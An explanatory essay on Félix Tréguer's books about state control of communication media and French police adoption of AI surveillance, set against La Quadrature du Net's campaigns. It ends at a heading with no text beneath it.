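# Félix Tréguer's books on state surveillance and La Quadrature du Net's critique

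## Félix Tréguer, La Quadrature du Net and the two books

Félix Tréguer is a political scientist who studies how states monitor and control communication. He is also an activist in La Quadrature du Net, a French association that defends civil liberties in the digital world. He has written two books on state surveillance, both of which grew out of fights he took part in. In "L'utopie déchue" ("The Fallen Utopia", 2019), he traces the conflict between states and new means of communication from the printing press onwards, and argues that states have regained control each time, including over the internet. In "Technopolice" (2024), he asks why police forces adopt artificial intelligence and how its use becomes legal.

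### Researcher and activist

Tréguer worked for La Quadrature du Net before he wrote about it. Tréguer (2017) recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Pouvoir et résistance dans l'espace public*, that he handled the group's legal and institutional affairs from 2009 to 2012 and has been a volunteer since. His biography on about:intel, a website he edited, lists research posts at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and at Sciences Po in Paris. In one research project, he studied how French intelligence agencies obtained legal cover for surveillance they had been carrying out illegally, a process that ended with the Intelligence Act of 2015. La Quadrature du Net fought that law, first in parliament and then in court, and Tréguer has advised civil society groups in similar lawsuits.

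The biography also calls him a founding member, although the group already existed when he arrived. Activists and promoters of free software (software that anyone may use, study and change) started it in 2008 as an informal collective. Long-standing participants turned it into an association under French law in 2013, and "founding member" probably refers to the creation of that association.

The name La Quadrature du Net is a play on squaring the circle. The group's founders held that nobody could effectively control the flow of information by law and technology without damaging public freedoms. An early campaign opposed the Hadopi law of 2009, which threatened to cut off internet access for people who shared music or films without permission. The magazine Ballast places the group at the forefront of that fight. Other early campaigns concerned online censorship and net neutrality, the principle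 that network operators should treat all traffic alike.

The group has only a handful of employees. It lobbies legislators with proposed amendments and open letters. It also litigates, and La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance* page lists years of cases before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union. It uses the public's right of access to administrative documents to obtain tender documents and technical specifications for local surveillance projects. It also campaigns in public, sometimes in combination with legal action. In September 2022, 15,248 people joined a complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, against surveillance cameras, facial recognition and mass police databases, according to La Quadrature du Net's *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice* (2022). The group's emphasis has shifted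 among these methods, and La Quadrature du Net's *2024 Activity Report* explains that it put most of its energy into public campaigning that year because it had found political decisions so hard to influence.

### From the thesis to the books

Tréguer dates his thesis from a dispute at the "eG8", a forum on internet regulation that President Nicolas Sarkozy opened in Paris on 24 May 2011. Sarkozy had invited the heads of large technology, telecoms and media companies. He had been calling for a "civilised" internet, and he told the audience that governments were the only legitimate representatives of the general will. Activists at the forum, including La Quadrature du Net's co-founder Jérémie Zimmermann, replied at an improvised press conference. They appealed to democracy and the rule of law, principles that representative governments themselves claim to rest on.

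By then, Tréguer was losing faith in his own side's assumptions. He describes his younger self as a naive offspring of technological ideology who had believed the internet was a historical force that by its nature led towards emancipation. He wanted to explain why that hope had mostly been defeated. He defended the thesis at the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences (EHESS) in Paris on 2 November 2017.

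*L'utopie déchue*, published in Paris in September 2019 (Fayard, 2019), is a reworking of the thesis. It keeps the subtitle, "a counter-history of the internet", the opening quotation from Antonio Gramsci and many sentences of the introduction. Tréguer takes the term "counter-history" from the philosopher Michel Foucault. It means history told from the side of the defeated, to show that the present order came out of conflict. Tréguer also calls the book a *droit d'inventaire*, after an heir's right to take stock of an estate, debts included, before accepting it. The book's tone is harsher than that of the thesis. In the introduction to the thesis, Tréguer deplores the "colossal" ecological damage done by digital technology. In the matching passage of the book, he goes further and finds it reasonable to think that it would have been better not to invent the computer.

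A second publisher, Agone, reissued the book as "Contre-histoire d'Internet" on 15 September 2023, in a 464-page paperback (Tréguer, 2023). In *Internet*, a review of that edition in À contretemps, Sébastien Navarro admits that he had expected a plea for a cleaned-up, virtuous internet and found something broader and more radical.

"Technopolice", subtitled "La surveillance policière à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle" (police surveillance in the age of artificial intelligence), followed in 2024 from a third publisher, Divergences. It has 233 pages. Le Mauff describes the book as a blend of personal accounts, journalistic investigation and theory in *A Panopticon for All*, a review published in French in March 2025 and in English in February 2026.

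Tréguer does not appear to have published another book since, and neither of the two seems to have an English edition. In *Felix Tréguer, The Fallen Utopia*, Rossi (2021) reviews the French text under an English translation of its title. Tréguer's shorter essay on the police, *Everybody Hates the Technopolice*, is available in English, translated by Jessica Saxby. It starts from Aldous Huxley's 1946 remark that liberty had once depended to a considerable extent on inefficient government.

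### From the open internet to the street

La Quadrature du Net formed to defend file-sharers and an open network, but later turned to street cameras. *Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre* (Lecoquierre and Tréguer, 2021), an interview that Marion Lecoquierre began in September 2020, gives the fullest explanation of this change. From 2015 the group worked mainly on counter-terrorism and surveillance laws, and on the state of emergency, which the authorities used to place some environmental activists under house arrest. While doing this work, its members noticed that police forces were adopting, for use in cities, the computing techniques that states and large companies already used to watch people online.

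The group became alarmed at the end of 2017, when the press reported plans for a "Big Data Observatory" in Marseille. Tréguer recalls that French media were then covering facial recognition in China and predictive policing in the United States, while similar projects in France went almost unnoticed. In *Technopolice*, a set of slides for a conference in Los Angeles, another member, Simon (2022), justified the group's change of subject by arguing that techniques "tested and refined in the digital space" were moving into the physical world. The group therefore had relevant expertise. Through 2018 it published on the Marseille project, a similar one in Nice and what it saw as the CNIL's inaction.

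The Technopolice campaign began in September 2019. Its name combines "technology" and "police", and plays on *polis*, the Greek word for the city as a political community. A friend of the group suggested the name. When members searched for it online, they found that the Interior Ministry already used it for twice-yearly meetings where officials, police officers and companies discussed new equipment. They kept the name as a joke at the ministry's expense. In May 2019, soon after registering the web domain, they received an invitation to the ministry's next meeting, on the "social acceptability" of facial recognition. They attended and gathered useful information on current projects.

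By Le Mauff's count, about thirty human rights organisations launched the campaign together, including the Human Rights League and a magistrates' union. It targeted the "Safe City", the industry's name for urban projects that join cameras, sensors and databases for policing. The manifesto, in La Quadrature du Net's *Technopolice*, lists projects in about eight places. In Saint-Étienne, for instance, a start-up and the local authorities were installing microphones in low-income areas to alert the police to suspicious noises. The manifesto ends by calling for "unyielding resistance" rather than better safeguards.

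Tréguer says the campaign's first aim was to end the secrecy around these projects. La Quadrature du Net set up a public forum where residents, journalists and researchers could pool what they found, and wrote guides to methods anyone could copy, such as requesting administrative documents. It also wanted local collectives to act on their own. By the end of 2024, it reported new groups in Lyon and the Paris area, alongside an active one in Marseille, and considered the local movement "somewhat independent" of the association.

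La Quadrature du Net still worked on internet freedoms, and in May 2024 it went to court over the government's blocking of TikTok in New Caledonia. But it acknowledged that online censorship had not been a priority that year, and its newer work concerned welfare algorithms, data centres and artificial intelligence. In 2008 the activists were defending the internet against the state, but by 2019 much of their work was opposing technologies that the state was buying.

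### The concepts

The theory in "L'utopie déchue" rests mainly on three ideas. The first is the public sphere (*espace public*), meaning the places and media in which a society argues about politics. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the term famous in 1962 with an account of how the bourgeoisie, from the 17th century, began to reason publicly about the state in newspapers and social circles. Tréguer keeps the term but rejects the picture of rational discussion among equals, which historians have since criticised as largely a fiction. He sees the public sphere as a field of conflict over what people may say, see and think, in which some of the parties belong to the state. One of his examples, in the Fayard edition, is the night of 17 October 1534, when opponents of the Catholic Church put up violently anti-papal posters in the streets of Paris and four other towns. The posters brought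 written texts to places where crowds could gather, and King Francis I responded by repressing Protestants and their printers.

Reason of state (*raison d'État*) is the doctrine that the state's preservation and strength justify its acts. It took shape in the 16th century, and Giovanni Botero defined it in 1589 as knowledge of the means to found, preserve and enlarge a firm domination over peoples. His definition leaves out justice and the common good. The practice is older. Philip the Fair, king of France from 1285 to 1314, used legal theories of necessity to justify new taxes for his wars. Following Foucault, Tréguer treats the state more as this way of reasoning than as a set of institutions, and the reasoning can spread to people who hold no public office.

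*Dispositif*, which has no settled English translation, is Foucault's word for a mixed set of institutions, laws, techniques and discourses through which power works. A prison, for example, consists of walls and locks, but also of a penal code, a daily timetable, expert reports and theories about reforming criminals, and no single element explains its effects. Tréguer applies the concept to the public sphere, in which the printing press or the internet is only one component among many. He seems to apply it again to the Safe City, which Le Mauff quotes him as calling "a mechanism of power". A new machine therefore cannot by itself overturn the arrangement around it, and Tréguer thinks internet activists were wrong to believe it could.

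"Technopolice" also requires some technical distinctions. Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images to detect objects, movements or behaviour, without necessarily identifying anyone's face. A project has used it to look for abandoned luggage in several large railway stations, including the Gare du Nord in Paris. La Quadrature du Net points out that this involves finding and tracking the luggage's owner. The software can therefore follow a person through a crowd without knowing who they are.

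Facial recognition compares a face with stored images. It can verify a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or search a whole database for a match. The software produces a similarity score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is enough. Le Mauff retells a case from "Technopolice" in which police arrested a young Roma woman for shoplifting. Software gave a "69% similarity" between her and a person under an order to leave the country. The two did not look alike, but she became subject to a deportation order.

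Predictive policing software uses past data to estimate where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved, and it needs no cameras. The company Sûreté Globale, which works with the city of Montpellier and the Paris police prefecture, sells a program called Map Revelation that turns records of offences, calls to the police and impounded cars into maps and forecasts. Lecoquierre and Tréguer group all of these tools together as "technopolice" because the same cities and companies tend to combine them. The risks differ, however, because a wrong match affects one person, while a bad forecast can send patrols to a whole neighbourhood.

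### One member's books

Tréguer wrote both books alone, and La Quadrature du Net describes "Technopolice" as the work of "one of our members". Neither book is a statement of the group's policy, and in "L'utopie déchue" he partly reassesses it. Looking back on ten years of activism, Tréguer writes in the Fayard edition that "we" won a few victories but failed collectively, and sometimes erred through pride and naivety. By "we" he means a whole movement, but the judgment is his own. The book came out in the same month the Technopolice campaign began, so the failures it describes are those of the earlier struggle over the internet.

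"Technopolice" is closer to the group's daily work, since the campaign had been running for five years when the book appeared. Tréguer calls his part in that campaign action research, meaning research by people who are trying to change what they study. This gave him material that an outside academic might have struggled to get, including the ministry's meeting. But in the interview with Lecoquierre and Tréguer, he conceded that he had not yet been able to do fieldwork among the officers who used these tools, which made it hard to know what the tools changed in practice.

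For shorter texts, it can be unclear whether the author is Tréguer or the group. The English translation of *Everybody Hates the Technopolice* carries Tréguer's name, but Saxby's introduction to it, *The Ambivalence of Surveillance*, credits the essay to "the collective TechnoPolice" and dates it to 2018. Another member, Martin Drago, has also written a book, on struggles against video surveillance (Drago, 2025). He starts from the complaint that most writing on the subject dwells on the endless growth of the state's powers, and instead meets people who refused the cameras.

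## How states regained control of new media, from printing to the internet

Tréguer builds "L'utopie déchue" on a sequence he sees recurring over five centuries. A new means of communication appears, and dissenters use it to reach people they could not reach before. The authorities lose control and respond with harsh, often clumsy measures. They then regain control by learning to supervise the medium or use it themselves. In the introduction to the Fayard edition, he writes that the internet's pioneers hated the state and also laughed at it, because its early attempts at regulation showed so little technical knowledge. He thinks they underestimated the state, which eventually "passed the test".

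### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg had a working press by about 1450, and by the end of the century more than 200 European towns had printers. Religious dissenters soon saw what they could do with it. Between 1517 and 1520, according to the Fayard edition, booksellers sold nearly 300,000 copies of Martin Luther's writings. (Navarro's review in À contretemps gives this as the figure for the Ninety-five Theses alone, but Tréguer is counting all of Luther's works.)

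In France, the anti-papal posters of October 1534, known as the Placards, ended a period of relative tolerance. The following January, as Tréguer recounts in his thesis, the crown banned all printing in the kingdom. It could not enforce the ban and lifted it a month later. Repression also drove printers abroad, and from 1540 clandestine networks brought in many Calvinist books from Geneva, often with a false address on the title page. After the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, the pamphlets became more political, and some defended a people's right to take up arms against a murderous king.

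The crown's Catholic enemies also used printing, which weakened the monarchy without favouring any one cause. From 1585 the Catholic League, a party hostile to any compromise with Protestants, worked with nearly two hundred printers and produced more than a thousand books, pamphlets and posters in under ten years. In 1588 the League drove King Henri III out of Paris.

### The state as a way of reasoning

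To explain how rulers regained control, Tréguer needs a theory of the public sphere in which the state is a participant, and he does not find one in Habermas. Habermas holds that discussion among equals can end in a consensus that gives public decisions their democratic legitimacy. Tréguer objects in the Fayard edition that this makes the public sphere a vassal of the state, because its role becomes to help representative government run smoothly. He thinks Habermas started from how such governments describe themselves rather than from what they did.

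Habermas also overlooked many of the people involved. The thesis describes how Parisians around 1750 set insulting verses about Louis XV's mistress to familiar tunes, and how police informers carried the words back to Versailles. Tréguer borrows a different account of the public sphere's origins from the philosopher Marcel Gauchet. In this account, the doctrine that justified royal secrecy also gave the public something to discuss, because once rulers claimed to follow a calculation of the state's interest, outsiders could try to reconstruct that calculation and judge it.

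Foucault's idea of the state as a way of reasoning lets Tréguer follow one argument through regimes that had little else in common. In 1837, under a constitutional monarchy, the interior minister, Adrien de Gasparin, told parliament that a government monopoly on the telegraph was no privilege, since "the government is everyone". In 1949, under the Fourth Republic, François Mitterrand, then a junior minister, defended the government's use of radio as its mouthpiece, saying that those who represented democratic institutions came first among those with authority to speak. Tréguer notes the similarity between the two statements. Sarkozy's speech at the eG8 in 2011, under the Fifth Republic, justified control of the internet in similar terms.

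### Five strategies

Tréguer calls the means of control the "police of the public sphere", using "police" in its older, broader sense of keeping a society in order. They consist of five strategies that took shape in the 16th century and that governments have adapted since.

French lawyers usually reserve the word "censorship" for bans that apply before publication. In his thesis, Tréguer prefers the broader usage of the publisher Jean-Jacques Pauvert, for whom censorship exists whenever any power stops someone from speaking freely, by whatever means. Surveillance means gathering knowledge about people, their opinions and their letters. Secrecy hides the state's acts and motives, which gives rulers an advantage over rivals, spares them from justifying themselves and adds to their mystique. Propaganda spreads the government's version of events. Centralisation of communication technology leaves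 officials with only a few printers or network operators to control.

The writings of the jurist Jean Bodin show how closely censorship and surveillance were linked. In 1576 he held up the Roman censors as a model. These magistrates counted the population for taxation and policed its morals. Bodin wanted the authorities to know people's opinions and habits well enough to detect corruption before anyone broke a law. He told those who feared so much official knowledge that only cheats wanted to hide their affairs, and that good people did not fear the light. Tréguer remarks that this defence is familiar from today's debates on internet surveillance.

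The table sets one case from printing beside one from the internet for each strategy. All of them come from the thesis.

| Strategy | Printing in France | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | In 1521 Francis I forbade printers to publish religious books that the Faculty of Theology had not examined. | In March 2011 a French law brought back censorship by administrative order. |
| Surveillance | In 1708 the head of the Paris police set up a network of infiltrators and informers. | In 2015 the French Intelligence Act gave internet surveillance a legal basis. |
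| Secrecy | In 1766 the king warned the Parlement, a high court, to keep its protests to him secret and not turn them into pamphlets. | In December 2010 France and the United States tried, outside the law, to censor WikiLeaks as it published US diplomatic cables. |
| Propaganda | From 1631 the *Gazette de France* appeared under royal patronage, on condition that it celebrated those in power. | Donald Trump, a master of digital propaganda in Tréguer's eyes, won the US presidency. |
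| Centralisation | In the 17th century Cardinal Richelieu gave Paris booksellers near-perpetual monopolies, and they policed publications in return. | The US National Security Agency formed partnerships with large internet companies, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. |

The two columns match well for censorship, surveillance and secrecy. The match is weak for propaganda, because Trump won in 2016 as the challenger to the party in office, which makes his campaign poor evidence of a state regaining control. Centralisation also means something different in each column, since Richelieu created the booksellers' monopolies, whereas the internet companies grew large by themselves and the intelligence agencies then made use of them.

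### The telegraph, the telephone and the radio

Between the printing press and the internet, new media often skipped the first stages of this sequence. Tréguer writes in the thesis that after printing, those in power no longer let new techniques surprise them. From 1793, the revolutionary government funded France's optical telegraph, a chain of towers with movable signals, and reserved it for the army and the administration. Dissenters never had it, yet when Gasparin argued for a state monopoly bill in 1837, he asked parliament to imagine what the silk workers of Lyon, whose revolt had ended three years earlier, might have done with a telegraph. A likelier reason for the bill was that speculators had secretly used the state's network for almost two years to send stock prices to the provinces, and no law allowed the courts to convict them. Parliament approved the monopoly by 212 votes to 37.

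Businesses wanted the telegraph too, and in 1850 the state opened it to private users. Senders had to prove their identity, and telegraph offices kept a record of every message. Office directors could refuse messages that offended public order or morality. The government let private companies take the early risks of the telephone from 1879, then nationalised the companies ten years later.

Radio comes closer to the pattern. By the late 1920s French radio clubs had nearly 60,000 members, many of whom had learned to use radio as soldiers. The state gave amateurs their own frequencies but also created a "police of the air" to listen to them, and in the 1930s sent it to infiltrate clubs with communist or pacifist links. Private stations broadcast propaganda for the Vichy regime during the Second World War, and afterwards the government made radio a public monopoly. Rossi therefore singles out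 radio as a repeat of what happened with printing. Governments and businesses also divided up control of the telegraph and the telephone, but rebels had hardly used either.

### Computers as tools of technocracy and of liberation

The second of the book's four parts covers 1930 to 1980 and reverses the sequence, because the computer served the state from the start. Navarro's review in À contretemps retells the story of the machine that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began building for the US military in 1943. It weighed 30 tonnes, and scientists later used it for calculations that led to the hydrogen bomb. For years afterwards, computers symbolised technocracy, or rule by experts and administrators. In December 1964, students in the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley protested with punched cards, which fed data into the computers of the time.

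Part of the American counterculture then decided to take over the computer. In October 1972, the first issue of the periodical *People's Computer Company* complained that computers were mostly used to control people and called for computers that would free them. In January 1984, Apple advertised its Macintosh on television with an athlete hurling a hammer at Big Brother's screen. Tréguer opens the Fayard edition with this scene because it shows how completely the computer's image had changed from a tool of control to a tool of liberation.

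Tréguer gives equal attention to opponents of computerisation. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* caused a scandal by revealing SAFARI, a French government computer project. Four years later, the official Nora-Minc report on the computerisation of society offered a way to resolve such disputes. According to À contretemps's summary of Tréguer's reading, the report presented technology as a neutral force that could reconcile the state's plans with citizens' wish for autonomy. CLODO, a group in the Toulouse area whose name stood for a committee to "liquidate or divert" computers, disagreed and set fire to computer sites in the early 1980s. Tréguer recovers the history of these opponents in keeping with his idea of counter-history. He thinks later internet activists had forgotten that people had once opposed computers themselves.

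### Subversion and "re-feudalisation"

The third part, which covers 1980 to 2001, is about the people who put the liberating idea into practice. "Hacking" began as Massachusetts Institute of Technology students' slang for an ingenious technical fix. By the 1980s, some hackers had made it political. They wrote free software, ran independent servers for social movements and spread encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. According to the thesis, their campaigns blocked the most repressive government plans of the 1990s.

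In *Hacker l'espace public*, Tréguer (2014) still saw much promise in this tradition. He took the term "insurrectional citizenship" from the anthropologist James Holston, who studied how residents of Brazilian cities contest official policy, sometimes by breaking the law. Tréguer applied it to WikiLeaks and to the French site Copwatch, whose activists published photographs of police officers and lists of their names, sometimes with screenshots of their Facebook pages. He conceded that even supporters of watching the police found this hard to reconcile with the right to privacy. Still, he thought such groups had to some extent freed public scrutiny of power from its legal limits. He also repeated Holston's warning that elites respond by cutting back rights. His 2019 book describes the same struggle but shifts the focus from the uprising to this response.

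In the fourth part, Tréguer calls that response "re-feudalisation", Habermas's word for the decline of the public sphere under powerful organisations. That part covers 1990 to 2020, so it overlaps with the years of subversion. Police were already pursuing hackers around 1990. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, authorities in France, the United States, Spain and Britain arrested people linked to the Anonymous movement for "digital sit-ins". The sit-ins had briefly taken down the websites of companies that activists accused of helping to censor WikiLeaks.

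The last chapter of this part concerns the large technology firms, which gather information about their users for profit and can remove posts on a vast scale. Both abilities are useful to governments. Tréguer writes of a "hybridisation" of public and private power, and Rossi notes that he adopts Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for a system that turns people's lives into data to be accumulated. Tréguer's theory that the state is a way of reasoning helps explain how a company can do the state's work, by watching users or deleting posts, without becoming part of its institutions.

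### Two mistaken beliefs

Tréguer blames the activists' defeats partly on the strength of their opponents and partly on two "stubborn utopias" that misled them, which he names at the end of the introduction to the Fayard edition.

Tréguer traces the belief that a technology can by itself overturn centuries-old power relations to a 19th-century faith that the progress of machines is progress towards freedom and equality. The historian James Carey called the modern form of this faith the "rhetoric of the technological sublime". Tréguer grants that a utopia can be useful because it gives people something to fight for, not only against. But this one also made activists too confident of winning and left blind spots in their analysis. He goes far in the other direction at the end of the book, where he asks whether to stop computerisation altogether.

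The thesis also questions the belief that human rights, once a country has placed them at the top of its law, are a lasting safeguard against authoritarian tendencies. It gives an example from the French Revolution. In July 1791 the National Assembly passed a law protecting the secrecy of letters. Less than two years later, in April 1793, with the country at war, the Committee of Public Safety ordered officials to open all mail from abroad.

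Yet Tréguer still sees a use for rights, drawing on the philosopher Claude Lefort. Lefort argued that once a society makes human rights its ultimate reference, its existing laws are always open to question. Even if a government bends the courts to its will, opponents can still challenge it in the name of principles it claims to honour, and they can demand rights that no law yet recognises. Rights in this sense matter only when people organise to invoke them. Tréguer writes that he spent ten years doing this, and Lefort's argument gives him a reason to keep bringing lawsuits even though he has lost faith in legal guarantees.

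In his thesis, Tréguer makes the same criticism of the American law professors who shaped his generation of activists, among them Lawrence Lessig and Yochai Benkler. He thinks they treated the problem as a political system that had strayed from its constitution and could be repaired with good legislation. Another of them, Tim Wu, had already described a sequence like Tréguer's in *The Master Switch* (2010), which found that states and markets had brought each supposedly revolutionary medium in the United States under control since the late 19th century. Tréguer adds a longer timescale, French material and a less trusting view of the state.

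### Could a state fail to regain control?

Tréguer explains in his thesis that he selected episodes because they echo the present, so some of the repetition must come from that choice. A recurring sequence is informative only if some case could break it, and the thesis does contain several episodes that look like failures of control.

18th-century France is the best candidate for a case where the state failed to regain control. Tréguer himself titles a section "the failure of compression". Historians estimate that more than half of the books circulating in the country after 1750 came from foreign presses. The authorities sent nearly a thousand people to the Bastille over the book trade between 1659 and 1789, but Malesherbes, the official who ran the censorship from 1750 to 1763, admitted that no rules could hold back the contraband. Diderot joked that authors should beg for a ban because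 it improved sales. The Revolution of 1789 then abolished the old press laws, and in 1790 alone about three hundred new periodicals appeared in Paris.

The old monarchy never regained control of printing, but its successors did to a degree. Tréguer can count this as a recovery because he defines the state as a way of reasoning that outlives any particular regime. Rossi finds that the book's idea of the state sometimes lacks "sociological finesse", but adds that this does not matter, since Tréguer wants to place current debates in a long history rather than analyse particular policies. That is too generous, because if any later government that censors counts as the state recovering control, hardly any revolution could count as a defeat.

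The broad definition also hides disagreements between officials. The thesis describes how Malesherbes used his position as censor to help Diderot and d'Alembert publish the *Encyclopédie*. It also describes how the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to help dissidents abroad get around internet censorship in 2010, until Sarkozy overruled him and told him to promote regulation. These cases suggest that control sometimes depended on who won an argument inside the government, which a single "reason of state" cannot explain.

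Two later cases also fit Tréguer's argument poorly. In 1881 France gave up prior censorship of the press for good in peacetime and left the courts to punish offences after publication. Tréguer replies that the press had by then become commercial and less political, and his broad definition of censorship includes the courts' punishments. But for a newspaper editor, a trial after publication is an improvement on a ban before it. The second case is encryption, which the French state long restricted and then liberalised. Rossi observes that end-to-end encryption has become steadily more accessible, although police and intelligence agencies keep attacking it.

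Governments have lost particular powers, some of them permanently, and have usually compensated with other strategies. Although the sequence suggests that they end up with as much control as before, Tréguer's cases cannot settle this without some way of measuring control.

### Broca's rival account

Alexandre's review *Les ruses de la raison numérique* presents another explanation of the same disillusion, in which companies play the leading role. In the book under review, "Pris dans la toile" ("Caught in the Web", 2025), Sébastien Broca follows the critics of digital technology and asks how ideas of free expression and free enterprise came to justify the dominance of a few firms. He draws on about a thousand documents from France and the United States, including court rulings, articles and tweets.

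Tréguer's account begins in the 1990s, when defenders of online freedom, sympathetic politicians and internet businesses campaigned together to have online speech treated as a fundamental liberty. They won limited liability for companies that host other people's content, and the principle of net neutrality. Platforms grew under these rules, and governments welcomed their growth. Industry also absorbed many of the tools that activists had designed as alternatives. Alexandre reports Tréguer's finding that rights groups several times sided with the industry against regulators. Broca regards La Quadrature du Net as the French counterpart of one such group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded in the United States in 1990.

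Tréguer's and Broca's accounts overlap, since Tréguer also writes about the commercial takeover of the activists' internet and says capitalism is part of the explanation. But Tréguer argues that the activists underestimated the state and lost most of their battles to it, whereas Broca argues that they won some important ones and companies took most of the benefit. Net neutrality and limited liability fit Broca's account better, while the Intelligence Act and the prosecution of hackers fit Tréguer's.

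Alexandre complains that Broca makes the outcome look inevitable by working backwards from the present through a mass of texts, treating "big tech" as a single actor and making the law seem to favour it every time. Much the same complaint applies to Tréguer, with the state in place of big tech. But Broca's version is more uncomfortable for La Quadrature du Net, because it implies that some of the group's arguments were useful to the companies it now opposes.

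## Why police forces adopt AI surveillance

*Everybody Hates the Technopolice*, Tréguer's essay on police technology, gives four reasons why French police forces have adopted artificial intelligence: industrial policy, the control of protest, the management of a large bureaucracy and the wish to appear reformed. Large technology companies are present in this account from the start, as suppliers, research partners and lobbyists, whereas in *L'utopie déchue* they matter mainly in the last part. The essay must be later than the 2018 date that Saxby gives, since it cites a book and a newspaper article from 2021 and mentions in a note that police drone flights resumed in April 2022.

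### The Marseille and Nice documents

In early 2018, La Quadrature du Net asked Marseille's town hall for documents on its planned Big Data Observatory. They arrived a few weeks later, and Tréguer describes them as a plan for "predictive policing". The city wanted to combine data from the police, transport networks, hospitals and social media so that security staff could analyse the past, assess the present and anticipate the future. La Quadrature du Net's *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025) reports that the specifications included a function to assess the risk of "dangerous gatherings" from tweets by identifying who was organising them and who had posted first. The designers also hoped to use location data from mobile phone operators.

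The Nice document, which came from another source, outlined a trial that the city was negotiating with fifteen companies and research organisations, led by the defence group Thales. It opened with the "rampant urbanization of the planet" and grouped natural disasters with crime and terrorism as risks to manage. The partners would collect as much existing data as possible, look for "weak signals" of trouble and send predictions to a command centre.

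Papers like these are good evidence of what officials wanted, what companies offered and who paid, but poor evidence of what police officers do. Marseille is an example. According to La Quadrature du Net, the contractor, Engie Ineo, built a map of events, roadworks, demonstrations and incidents, mainly to help staff spot scheduling conflicts. An algorithm scored planned events by what had happened near similar ones, but the city never implemented the crime forecasting. The Covid lockdowns then left the map with no events to show, and the municipal police made little use of it afterwards. "We're not using it as much as we should," a source in the force said. In June 2023, a councillor from the city's new left-wing majority presented a public version that helps residents find markets.

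Picaud's *Peur sur la ville* (2021) also describes Safe City projects in Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes, so the campaign did not invent the trend. But an academic discussion of that study, *A propos de Peur sur la ville* (2021), calls the projects experiments, some very advanced, and finds it too early to define a European safe city. In slides from February 2020, La Quadrature du Net quotes even a Thales executive as saying that no city was yet asking to connect everything, because budgets were too small. The documents therefore help to explain why authorities start such projects more than why officers would use the results.

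### Industrial policy

Tréguer considers industrial policy the most important reason police forces in France adopt AI surveillance. Public money pays first for research and then for local trials, which give municipal police forces new tools free or cheaply and let companies adjust their products to real conditions. In Valenciennes, the Chinese company Huawei offered its video analysis free. In Nice, the public investment bank Bpifrance supplied 11 million of the project's 25 million euros in grants and repayable advances. Marseille's observatory had a budget of only 1.5 million euros, of which 600,000 came from a European fund meant to reduce inequalities between regions. Tréguer writes in *Doing Action-Research on Algorithmic Urban Policing* (2021) that such trials let companies "crash-test" their products, usually without a proper legal framework.

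Politicians openly said they wanted to help French industry. In 2019 Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs and a former executive at the defence group Safran, said French industry needed trials of facial recognition to progress. According to Tréguer, the state also held almost a third of the voting rights in both Thales and the biometrics company Idemia, so it stood to gain as a shareholder when public bodies bought from them.

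The companies supplied expertise as well as software. Marseille's contract required Engie Ineo to provide the lawyer who would write the project's legal analyses. In the interview with Lecoquierre and Tréguer, he remarks that someone working for a company that wants the most complete surveillance tool possible is unlikely to be overzealous.

The English translation of the essay puts European security research funding at 3.8 million euros for 2007 to 2013 and 8 million for 2014 to 2020. These figures must be in billions, since 8 million would be less than Bpifrance gave to Nice alone. The campaign's slides give 11 billion for 2014 to 2020, perhaps because they count more programmes.

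Subsidies explain why so many surveillance products are on sale, but they do not fully explain why police forces want them. The French state developed two forecasting systems itself. A data scientist in the government's open data office built PredVol, which forecast car thefts, and the Gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural areas, built PAVED. Sûreté Globale, the French company behind Map Revelation, became insolvent in 2018 and closed in May 2024. If support for industry were the main cause, the state would probably have built fewer systems itself and done more to protect a French supplier.

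### Control of protest

The yellow vest protests, which began in late 2018, alarmed the French government. In the summer of 2019, its national intelligence strategy made the surveillance of social movements a priority. Tréguer also points to a police file on people considered a threat to public security, which grew from about 40,000 in 2017 to 60,000 in 2020. The interior minister attributed the increase to serious public order problems since 2015.

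The file is weak evidence for this cause because police can add names to a database without artificial intelligence. Protest also may not account for all of the file's growth, since major terrorist attacks took place in Paris in 2015.

The research projects are better evidence. In one that began in 2019, the Paris police worked with Idemia, Thales and a start-up on software to predict crowd behaviour and locate suspects. In another, the national computing research institute INRIA worked with a company and the national police on planning the routes of demonstrations and positioning officers to control them. Marseille's tool had a similar function. Lecoquierre and Tréguer explain that staff would enter a march's route, and the software would check which parts the cameras covered and work out where to send police.

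Some of these tools could also help evacuate a stadium or a station, and the Paris project lists evacuation among its aims. Protest was clearly one reason for building them, but the documents do not show how important it was compared with the other reasons.

### Managing images and officers

France had almost 100,000 cameras in public places by 2018, far more than staff could watch. The industry's main lobby group argues that software must therefore monitor the footage. Tréguer observes that this automation is meant to solve a problem that earlier technology created. Staff cuts strengthen the case for automation. When the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region wanted facial recognition at the gates of two high schools, it told the CNIL that repeated staff cuts had left schools without enough people to control entry.

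Software also helps senior officers direct junior ones. The New York police introduced CompStat in 1994 under their chief, William Bratton, to collect and compare statistics on crime and the police response. Commanders in Paris later adopted it. La Quadrature du Net cites sociologists who found that statistical targets led officers to turn complainants away, reclassify offences and concentrate on cases easy to solve, such as drug possession.

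PredPol, an American program, marks "hotspots" where it calculates that crime is more likely. The sociologist Bilel Benbouzid, whom Tréguer quotes, considers it more a management tool than a predictive one. Superiors use it to direct patrols, and GPS in the cars lets them check how long officers stay at each hotspot. Like other workers, some officers object to this monitoring. In Los Angeles, police unions refused to let the force switch on the GPS devices, and an internal inquiry found that officers had sabotaged radio equipment that let a command centre hear their conversations.

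PAVED is the best evidence for this cause. The Gendarmerie tested the system, which forecasts burglaries and vehicle thefts, in 11 departments from October 2017 to April 2019. Researchers who followed 14 officers found that the officers valued its help with planning more than its predictions. Two economists estimated that each department had between 68 and 114 fewer vehicle thefts a year, but they could not be sure that the software's advice was responsible. They found no significant change in burglaries. The Gendarmerie then shelved its plan to extend PAVED to the whole country and published no evaluation.

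### Technology as a cure for police abuse

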